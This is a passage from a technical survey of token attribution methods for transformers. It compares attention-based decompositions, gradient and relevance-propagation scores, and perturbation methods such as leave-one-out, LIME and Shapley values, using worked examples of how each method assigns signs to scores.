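Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, added the feed-forward block to the analysis. This block holds about two-thirds of a typical layer's parameters. It never moves information between positions, but its input already mixes content from several tokens, and it can amplify some of that content over the rest. The output of its nonlinear function g is hard to divide among those tokens because g applied to a sum isn't the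 sum of g applied to each part. Kobayashi and colleagues divided it using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. This method multiplies each contribution to an input of g by g(s)/s, where s is the sum of all contributions to that input.

The parts then add up to the right total, but the rule can hide interactions. In the ReLU example above, s is −1 and g(s) is 0, so "superb" and "dull" both get zero. Removing "dull" would raise the output from 0 to 2, but the zeros don't show that "dull" suppressed "superb".

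To measure the effect of each part, Kobayashi and colleagues compared norm-based maps from before and after it, and defined the change as one minus the rank correlation between them. The feed-forward network changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, and layer normalisation changed them by 0.27 and 0.38. The residual connection and layer normalisation then cancelled much of the feed-forward network's effect. In most layers, the residual vector was more than twice as long as the network's output, and layer normalisation tended to shrink the few entries in which that output was unusually large. When the researchers ignored the 1% of entries that normalisation scales down most, the feed-forward network's effect fell to 0.09 in BERT-base and 0.02 in GPT-2.

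All these figures measure changes in norms. If a feed-forward block reversed the direction of the contribution of "dull" without changing its length, the map would look the same. The measured changes are therefore little evidence of how often these blocks reverse a word's effect.

### Why different weights can give the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights. Suppose a head reads from three tokens whose transformed vectors are the single numbers −1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give an output of 1.5, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

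Wiegreffe and Pinter based their objection to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights on the same kind of counting, but for a single logit. In a transformer head, alternative weights have to reproduce a whole vector, which is harder. The head's transformed vectors span at most as many dimensions as a value vector has entries, which is 64 in BERT-base. For a text of 128 tokens, this leaves at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions in which a position's weights can change without affecting the head's output.

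Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the component of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. On Wikipedia texts, effective and raw attention were identical below 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the texts got longer. Effective attention lacked the peak on separators that raw attention has in BERT's middle layers. This fits the norm-based finding that separators pass on little, although effective attention removes only contributions that cancel completely, while a norm is also low for vectors that are short.

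Effective attention can be negative, and Brunner and colleagues suggest that its signs may contain useful information. The three-token example gives reason for caution, because a negative weight makes a token that lowered the output appear to raise it. The effective weights are about −0.11, 0.21 and 0.32. The first token has a value of −1, so its effective weight gives a contribution of about +0.11, but the actual head used a weight of 0.3 and added −0.3.

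The result also depends on what the method preserves. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) uses a different projection that keeps both the head's output and the sum of the weights. In the example, this gives weights of about 0.29, 0.35 and 0.37, which are all positive and close to the original weights. Both projections reproduce the output exactly, so we can't tell from the output alone which is the better explanation.

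The argument about alternative weights also does not account for a limit on which weights a head can produce. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head can produce only weights that some set of queries and keys would generate. Queries and keys are short vectors, usually with 64 entries, which limits the possible patterns of scores across a long text. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than researchers had thought, but still not reliably unique.

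The weighted vectors α(t)f(x(t)) can still accurately describe what the head added to the residual stream even if other weights are possible, as with Jain and Wallace's alternatives.

### Following contributions through the whole model

An explanation of the model's prediction has to connect the layers. Attention rollout does this by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. If the classification token draws 0.5 of its content from position 3, and position 3 drew 0.4 of its content from "dull" one layer earlier, that route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the score of "dull". The total score is the sum over all such routes.

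Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the multiplication but replaced the attention weights. Their method, ALTI, splits the output of each attention block into one vector per token, using the 2021 decomposition. It then scores each vector by how close it is to the block's whole output y:

c(t) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T(t)‖₁),

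where T(t) is the vector from token t, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI rescales the scores at each position to sum to one and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

Unlike a norm, this score depends on direction. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), so that y is (2, 1) and ‖y‖₁ is 3. The first vector is a distance of 1.5 from y, so it scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The second is a distance of 3.5 from y, which would give 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, but the formula sets negative scores to zero. A token whose vector points against the block's output can therefore get the same score as one that contributes nothing.

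Accounting for direction seems to help a lot with ranking tokens. Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from short film reviews and measured the average drop in BERT's probability for its predicted class. The drop was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for the best gradient method and 0.074 for rollout. A separate test changed only how the method scores tokens within a layer. Scoring by distance to the output gave a drop of 0.300, and scoring by plain norms gave 0.134. But they reduced gradients to norms or averages of absolute values, so the comparison doesn't cover signed gradient scores.

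Even without the cut-off at zero, ALTI's scores wouldn't have the sign we need, because ALTI compares each vector with the output of an attention block rather than with the target score. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the final classifier so, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, it can't give separate explanations for different classes. For example, "dull" gets the same score whether we ask about a favourable or an unfavourable verdict.

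Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid reducing vectors to single numbers until the very end. At every position, DecompX keeps a separate vector for each input token, and these vectors add up to the position's actual vector. If x(j←k) is the part of position j's vector that comes from input token k, the attention step produces

z(i←k) = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕ(i, j) x(j←k) Wₕ,

where Wₕ combines the value and output matrices of head h. If "dull" reaches the classification token by two routes whose vectors are opposites, they cancel here. Rollout would have added two positive shares.

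DecompX adds the residual parts and splits layer normalisation as the 2021 method does. For the feed-forward block, it multiplies each contribution by g(s)/s, the rule that integrated gradients also gives, so it has the same problem with suppressed contributions. After the last layer, it passes each token's vector through the classifier and gets one signed number per token for every class. For each class, these numbers add up to the logit. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently beat gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods in faithfulness tests. They left LIME and SHAP out of the comparison, citing inefficiency and reliability problems.

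The logit can be divided among the tokens in many ways that add up to the same total, so a correct total doesn't show that the division is correct. For example, the learned constants in each layer don't belong to any particular token. DecompX divides each constant among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of the constant's dot product with each token's vector. Part of a token's score can therefore come from constants that are the same for every text, and when the score is near zero, they can determine its sign. Leaving the constants out would avoid this, but the scores would no longer add up to the logit.

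DecompX and some of the methods that work backwards from the output also treat the attention weights as fixed. Suppose "but" makes the classification token attend more to "dull" and less to "superb", while passing on almost nothing itself. Removing "but" could then change the prediction substantially, yet DecompX would credit the effect to "dull" and "superb" and give "but" a score close to zero.

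## The signs of gradient and relevance scores

Gradients account for every way a word can change the target score, including by changing the attention weights, an effect DecompX leaves out. They also have a sign, but its meaning depends on which change to the input we consider.

In symbols, the plain gradient of the target score f for a feature x is ∂f/∂x, and gradient×input is x · ∂f/∂x. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance between them. For feature i,

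IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

A function of one feature is enough to make these scores disagree. The function f(x) = x(3 − x) is 0 at x = 0, rises to 2.25 at x = 1.5 and then falls. Its gradient is 3 − 2x. At x = 2, where f is 2, the scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 − 2·2 | −1 | How fast does f change if x increases slightly from 2? |
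| Gradient×input | 2 · (−1) | −2 | How much would f change from x = 0 to x = 2 if its slope were −1 all the way? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 · 1 | +2 | How much higher is f at 2 than at 0? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1.5 | 0.5 · (−0.5) | −0.25 | How much higher is f at 2 than at 1.5? |

All four numbers are correct. The function f is higher at 2 than at 0 but lower than at 1.5, and it would fall if the value increased further.

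*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) calls the plain gradient a local attribution and the other scores global ones. In its example, an investor puts $100,000 in a fund that returns 1.05 times the money and $1,000 in one that returns ten times the money. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second fund. Gradient×input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Global attributions suit text better, since a tiny change to the embedding of "dull" doesn't produce another word.

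In a linear model, gradient×input exactly measures each feature's contribution relative to an input of zero. In a nonlinear model, it can have the wrong sign. For example, f(x) = x(3 − x) rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 2, but gradient×input at x = 2 is −2 because the slope has turned negative by then.

### Completeness and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

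Σᵢ IG(i) = f(x) − f(x′).

The scores add up to the difference between the target score for the input and for the baseline, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. This is clearly true of the total. If the film classifier gives the review +0.5 and the baseline 0, the words' scores add up to +0.5. If it gives the baseline +1.2, they add up to −0.7, even though the verdict on the review is still favourable.

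Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself. They use a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text. They concede that the zero embedding isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit. Another option is to average over many random baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the attributions then add up to the target score minus the baselines' mean score.

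Completeness constrains the scores of individual features much less than their total. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output difference of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

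Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and advise checking the total for each explanation. An error of a few per cent in the total is harmless for large scores but could change the sign of small ones.

### From an embedding to a word's score

A word enters a transformer as an embedding with hundreds of entries, and the gradient has one entry for each of them. To get a single score for the word, we have to summarise this vector. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, (2, 1), and its gradient is (2, −3):

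| Summary | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the gradient | (2 − 3) / 2 | −0.5 |
| Gradient×input | 2·2 + 1·(−3) | +1 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | √(4 + 9) | 3.6 |

The norms are never negative, so they discard the direction of the effect. The mean and the dot product both keep a sign, but here the signs differ. The mean corresponds to raising every entry of the embedding by the same amount, which has no particular meaning for a word. The dot product corresponds to lengthening the embedding, so it approximates the effect of having the word instead of a zero vector. It is the better choice for a signed score, although the approximation can fail as it does in the one-feature example. Integrated gradients avoids this choice, because adding up its scores over a word's entries keeps both the sign and completeness.

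This helps explain the example from Lopardo and colleagues, where gradient×input gave "questionable" a negative score but none of the three summaries of the plain gradient did.

Signs can also disappear when researchers process the scores. Ancona and colleagues exclude saliency maps from their comparison because these maps show the absolute value of each gradient and so can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes signed relevance scores for a forecasting model, then averages their absolute values to estimate how strongly each input matters.

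### Saturation and noisy gradients

A feature's gradient can be zero even when the feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient×input are both zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 1, because the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and the average slope of 1/2 is multiplied by the distance of 2.

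Saturation occurs when a unit in the network reaches its limit and stops responding to small changes in the input. Several enthusiastic words in a film review might have this effect, and the plain gradient for each word would then be zero, even though the words mattered.

Averaging along a path fixes this, but it includes gradients from points where the output hardly changes. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) divide the path for a typical image into a flat start, a stretch where the output changes quickly, and a plateau. Gradients on the flat stretches are mostly noise, and integrated gradients can change drastically when the image changes imperceptibly. Noise seems to affect signs too. Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested on the image classifier Inception V3 were poor at predicting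 the sign of a feature's effect.

Myana and colleagues propose ERIG, which divides the change in the target score at each step along the path among the pixels, using a softmax over their squared gradients. On average it was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, and its results on tests of pixel ranking were almost the same as those of the strongest competitors. But the softmax weights are all positive, so at each step every pixel gets a share with the same sign. If the target score rises all along the path, every pixel ends up with a positive score, including any that held the target score down.

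### How the sign depends on distance

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, question whether a negative gradient shows a negative contribution. They consider a version of integrated gradients that can average over only part of the path. A parameter σ sets how far the average extends from the input towards the baseline, with σ = 1 covering the whole path and values near 0 giving the plain gradient. They prove that changing σ can change the sign.

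The same happens with the function x(3 − x). On the path from the input 2 to the baseline 0, the average gradient over the fraction σ nearest the input is 2σ − 1. It is −1 at the input, zero over half the path and +1 over the whole path. The sign changes only because the comparison covers more of the path, since the function and the input stay the same.

In their proof, Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the model's log-probability as a mixture of waves that run along each pixel's possible values, not across the image. For simplicity, they assume that all pixels contribute equally and that each contributes at a single frequency, as a wave symmetric around the input. The averaged gradient then contains a factor sin(π(s − x)σω), where s is the baseline value, x the pixel's value and ω the frequency. As σ grows, this factor can change sign even though the wave's coefficient stays positive.

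The analysis also assumes that the network responds linearly to the perturbations. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and say it depends on the perturbations staying close to the input. The assumption is least secure for ordinary integrated gradients, because a path to a black image goes far from most photographs. The proof shows that signs can change, but not how often they do in real networks. The experiments use image classifiers, so they provide no direct evidence about transformers that process text.

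I also question what the proof counts as a positive contribution. A wave with a positive coefficient falls as well as rises, so its average slope is negative over some stretches. There, the negative sign correctly describes the difference between the two ends. The result is a good reason to state the baseline and the distance along with the sign, but it doesn't show that the sign is wrong for the comparison it describes.

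Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squaring the gradients before averaging, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. Squared gradients did better in their tests, which inserted or deleted pixels in order of importance. But squared scores can't be negative, so they don't show the direction of a pixel's effect.

### How relevance propagation assigns signs

As relevance propagation (LRP) works back from the target score, each layer must hand on the same total that it received, a requirement called conservation. The usual rule for a linear layer, the ε-rule, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input added to it:

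R(i) = Σⱼ z(i, j) / (Σₖ z(k, j) ± ε) · R(j),

where z(i, j) is the amount that input i added to unit j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one input adds 3 to a unit and another adds −1, for a total of 2. If the unit's relevance is also 2, the inputs get 3 and −1. If its relevance is −2, because the unit counts against the target, they get −3 and +1.

The scores can become very large when the inputs' contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, and a relevance of 1 is divided between them, they get scores of about 30 and −29. Some variants of LRP avoid this by passing relevance only through positive contributions, so their scores all have the same sign.

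LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP with the ε-rule is then the same as gradient×input, except that it replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. The slope and the ratio are identical for a ReLU, so the two methods give the same scores, with the same signs, in a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs. Transformers are different because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

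### Relevance through attention

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient×input breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer, one of which is layer normalisation. Doubling this layer's input leaves its output almost unchanged, because the layer divides by the input's standard deviation. The sum of the gradient×input scores at the layer's input measures the effect of this kind of scaling, so it is nearly zero whatever the total was at the output.

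The other part is attention. A token affects a head's output through both its value vector and the attention weights. We can treat x(3 − x) as a very simple attention head, with x as the value and 3 − x as the weight. (A real attention weight would lie between 0 and 1.) At x = 2, the weight is 1 and the output is 2. The value path contributes +2 to gradient×input and the weight path contributes −4, for a total of −2.

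Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Relevance then flows only through the values, not the queries or keys. You can do this by detaching those quantities from the gradient calculation and running gradient×input. Later work calls the method CP-LRP. In the small example, it gives x a score of 1 · 2 = +2, the full output.

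To test the method, they started with a text made entirely of "unknown" tokens and restored the real words from the highest score to the lowest. They measured the average probability of the correct class along the way, so higher is better:

| Scores used for the order | SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 0.708 |
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
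| Attention held fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Normalisation held fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both held fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from holding layer normalisation fixed. Holding attention fixed made little difference in this test, and on its own it slightly worsened the result on IMDb. It helped more in a second test, which removed the words with the smallest absolute scores first. In that test, holding both fixed instead of normalisation alone reduced the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56. As in Serrano and Smith's experiments, attention is at a disadvantage in the restoration test because its scores have no sign.

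AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) sends relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. Where a weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the relevance. The weight's half then goes back through a linear approximation of the softmax and is split equally between the query and the key. Achtibat and colleagues consider CP-LRP unfaithful because it ignores the route through the weights.

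In the small example, AttnLRP's rule assigns a relevance of 1 to the value and 1 to the weight. The weight is 3 − x, so the ε-rule splits its relevance into 3 for the constant and −2 for x. In total, x gets 1 − 2 = −1, compared with +2 under CP-LRP. Both methods conserve the output of 2, since AttnLRP's scores for x and the constant sum to −1 + 3 = 2. Conservation therefore doesn't determine the sign of the feature's score.

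### The same function, different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attribution scores, however they compute that output. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement, called implementation invariance, but LRP doesn't.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products also violates implementation invariance. Its example is y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so y is 24. A network can compute this as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). The rule splits relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12 in the first case and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

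Only the sizes change in this example, but the same rules can also change a sign. If a network computes x(3 − x) as 3x − x·x, the two terms at x = 2 are 6 and −4. Their relevance scores are the same, and all of this relevance goes to x, which gets a total of +2. Computing the same function the other way gave x a score of −1, because the constant received part of the relevance.

You et al. also trained small attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Such a network can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order and get the same result. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of integrated gradients matched perfectly. But integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance (giving the same scores for equivalent computations) doesn't guarantee agreement with measured effects.

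A standard transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this reordering. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much AttnLRP's scores in an ordinary language model depend on implementation.

### Comparing the two rules with leave-one-out

You and colleagues then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT models that classify film reviews. They masked one token at a time, measured the change in the predicted class's logit, and calculated the average correlation with each method's scores:

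| Method | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On the short SST reviews, ignoring the route through the softmax more than doubled the correlation, even though masking a token does change the attention weights. You et al. suggest that the linear approximation of the softmax is the problem. It describes the effect of a small change, but removing a token is a large one, so the estimate can be inaccurate enough that leaving the route out works better.

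On the longer IMDb reviews, the two methods were almost equal. The claim that the softmax rule does the most harm in middle and later layers fits SST better than IMDb. On SST, bypassing the softmax only in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for layers 1 to 6. On IMDb, bypassing it only in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while bypassing it only in the first seven raised it to 0.30.

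Tests that remove tokens in order of their scores also gave mixed results. The gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first was slightly larger for AttnLRP than for CP-LRP on SST (0.83 against 0.79), but larger for CP-LRP on IMDb (6.75 against 6.36).

The near-zero correlations for integrated gradients need some caution. You et al. normalised each explanation so that its scores added up to one. If they did this by dividing by the total, every score in an explanation with a negative total would change sign. The explanation's correlation with leave-one-out would also change sign, unless the leave-one-out scores had a negative total too. These sign changes could make a method's average correlation look weaker than it is.

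### What fixed attention leaves out

Changes in attention can matter even though CP-LRP matches better on SST. CP-LRP misses them, as DecompX did when it gave "but" almost no credit for shifting attention from "superb" to "dull". Suppose those two words have values of +4 and −4, and "but" changes their weights from 0.5 each to 0.3 and 0.7. The total then falls from 0 to 1.2 − 2.8 = −1.6.

If "but" has no other effect, CP-LRP gives "superb" +1.2, "dull" −2.8 and "but" zero, while leave-one-out gives "but" −1.6. Holding attention fixed also leaves out how a word's own key affects its attention weight.

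Plain gradients and AttnLRP include these effects, but their approximations can get the size or sign wrong. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work, which maps how features inside a language model influence one another, also holds the attention weights fixed. Its maps can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model read from the first position.

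## The signs of perturbation scores

Perturbation methods run the model on an altered text and compare its score with the original's, so they need no rules for passing credit back through a softmax. If removing "but" shifts attention from "dull" to "superb", the difference in scores includes the effect of that shift. The sign of the difference is correct for the two texts compared, but the same word can raise the score in one comparison and lower it in another, depending on which other words remain and what replaces it.

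### Leave-one-out

If F(x) is the target score for the whole text, the leave-one-out attribution of word i is

LOO(i) = F(x) − F(x without i).

Leave-one-out runs the model n + 1 times on a text of n words, once on the full text and once with each word removed. Every comparison keeps all the other words, so a word's score depends on how it interacts with them. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores "not bad" at +1, "bad" alone at −2, "not" alone at −0.5 and a text with neither word at 0. Leave-one-out then gives "bad" a score of 1 − (−0.5) = +1.5 and "not" a score of 1 − (−2) = +3.

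"Bad" gets a positive perturbation score because the classifier rates the phrase more favourably with the word than without it. Adding "bad" to the empty text, however, lowers the same classifier's score by 2, and both results are correct.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which compares many versions of the text instead of only those with one word missing. It describes each version by a list z with a 1 for every word that remains and a 0 for every word that is gone. To create a version, LIME picks at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It runs the model on each version and gives the result a proximity weight,

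π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is the version's distance from the original text (cosine distance, for text) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear model g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ w(i) z(i) by making the weighted squared error as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (F(z) − g(z))².

The coefficient w(i) is the attribution of word i. To keep explanations short, LIME selects a limited number of words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, then refits the coefficients using only those words.

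The sign of a score can depend on the width σ. If the fit includes each of the four versions of "not bad" once and sets the distance of the empty text to 1, "bad" scores +1.36 for σ = 0.5, +0.26 for σ = 1 and −0.20 for σ = 3. A narrow width gives the empty text almost no weight, so the result approaches leave-one-out. A very wide one weights all four versions equally.

No linear model can reproduce all four scores, whatever the width. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly nonlinear model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing users the result, which would at least warn them about phrases like this one.

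LIME can also be slow. In Ribeiro and colleagues' timing example, 5,000 samples took under three seconds for a random forest, but explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took about ten minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the explanation has statistical uncertainty because the samples are random. A coefficient close to zero could change sign from one run to the next. More samples reduce this noise, and Lopardo and colleagues derive the values that the coefficients approach for a small attention model. A survey, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), lists variants that choose samples more carefully, for example near the point where the model's decision changes, or that replace the linear model with a decision tree.

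### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a text, the average over all orders of adding the words is

φ(i) = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [F(S with i) − F(S)].

Here S runs over all sets of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

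The words in "not bad" can be added in only two orders. "Bad" changes the score by −2 if it comes first and by +1.5 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is −0.25. "Not" changes the score by −0.5 if it comes first and by +3 if it comes after "bad", so its Shapley value is +1.25.

| Score | not | bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect when added first | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
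| Leave-one-out | +3 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Shapley value | +1.25 | −0.25 | +1 |

The disagreement comes entirely from the interaction between the words. Their separate effects, −0.5 and −2, sum to −2.5, but the phrase scores +1, so the interaction adds 3.5. A word's effect when added first excludes the interaction. Leave-one-out credits the full 3.5 to each word, so the two scores sum to more than the phrase's +1. Shapley values credit half to each word, so the word with a separate effect of −2 scores −2 + 1.75 = −0.25.

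Removing "bad" lowers the score by 1.5, but its small negative Shapley value is easily misread to mean that removing it would raise the score slightly. Leave-one-out has the right sign for someone who wants to know what would happen without the word. Shapley values are better for dividing up the score, because they always add up to the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty one.

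Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output, a feature missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much whichever other features are present. This is a good argument for using Shapley values when all three properties are needed, but it doesn't show that averaging over the orders in which features are added is the right way to answer a question about one particular text.

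Exact values require a score for every subset of the words, which means 2ⁿ runs, or over a million for 20 words. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP therefore estimates them. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does but replaces the proximity weights. A version that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With these weights, and with all subsets included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weights are the same for k words kept and k words removed, whereas LIME favours versions close to the full text. They are infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the scores to add up correctly. LIME's own weights generally don't produce Shapley values.

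*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values with a manageable amount of computation by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. The predictor finds the passages of the context most similar to the text so far, and the token that follows each passage counts as a weighted vote for the next token. Under the paper's rule, a context token can have a positive value only if it is identical to the response token, and a negative value only if it is different. The word "not" could therefore never have a positive value for the answer "good", however strongly the language model relied on it. The values are exact for the voting predictor, but readers can infer little from their signs about how the language model used each token.

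### Redundant words

Leave-one-out can also miss important words. Suppose a model scores a review 1 if it contains "superb" or "brilliant", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both, removing either word leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives each word an attribution of zero. Each word's Shapley value is ½, because it raises the score by 1 when added first and by 0 when added second.

A developer who looked only at the leave-one-out scores would conclude that neither word mattered, although removing both would take the score to 0. Testing every pair would reveal the problem, but for 100 words that means 4,950 more runs, and it would still miss evidence that appears three times. Shapley values reveal redundant evidence but divide the credit among the copies, so each of ten sufficient words would get only 0.1.

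### What replaces a missing word

A transformer can't leave a word unspecified. Deleting the word moves every later word to a new position. Other options are to replace it with a mask token or a zero vector, to stop other positions from attending to it, or to fill the gap with sampled text and average the results. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using this kind of average, taken over possible values of the missing features given the ones that remain. In practice, SHAP often assumes that features are independent, so the replacements may not fit the rest of the input.

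*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a simple case to explain why unnatural replacements are a problem. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every attribution equals the word's score minus the mask token's score. The training data never contained that token, so its score depends mostly on accidents such as the random starting weights.

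The value a model gives the mask token can reverse the sign of a word's perturbation score. Suppose a mildly favourable word has a value of +0.6. If one training run happens to give the mask token +1, the word's perturbation score is −0.4. If another run gives the mask token −0.2, the score is +0.8, even though the two models may treat every real word identically.

Some critics argued that unnatural inputs make it impossible to tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model this isn't ambiguous, since replacing the word did change the output. They object instead that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, while attributions from unnatural inputs partly reflect the random seed.

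Hase and colleagues compared replacements by removing the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in different ways and measuring how accurately BERT and RoBERTa still classified the texts. Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on short film reviews, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa, deletion reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over sampled text was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

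The result for sampled text is surprising because sampled words should look more natural than a row of mask tokens, but accuracy is an imperfect measure of how natural an input is. For example, replacing "superb" with a sampled "terrible" produces an ordinary review that no longer matches its original label.

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text with at least half of its tokens removed and the original label kept. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. However, it produces a new model, and explanations of that model may not apply to an ordinary one that a company has already deployed.

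Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, leave the model as it is and average over its own predictions for the missing token. If p is the prompt and r the response, the score of token i is

A(i) = log [P(r | p) / Σₜ P(r | p with t at position i) · P(t | rest of p)].

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, with each term weighted by the probability the model assigns to t given the prompt on both sides of the gap. Unlikely replacements therefore add very little to the sum, which largely avoids the problem of unnatural inputs.

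The sign now has a different meaning, because the score compares the word with typical alternatives instead of with nothing. Suppose a prompt describes a film as "fine". The model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to "excellent", "fine" and "poor" in that position, and the probabilities of a favourable response to them are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.44, so the score for "fine" is log(0.4/0.44), or about −0.10. The score is negative because "fine", though mildly positive, is less positive than the average alternative.

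### DeltaTrace

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a real perturbation with the single backward pass of gradient methods. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once on a reference prompt, in which an end-of-sequence token replaces every token to be explained. It scores each run by F, the log-probability of a fixed response, and divides the difference between the two scores, ΔF, among the replaced tokens.

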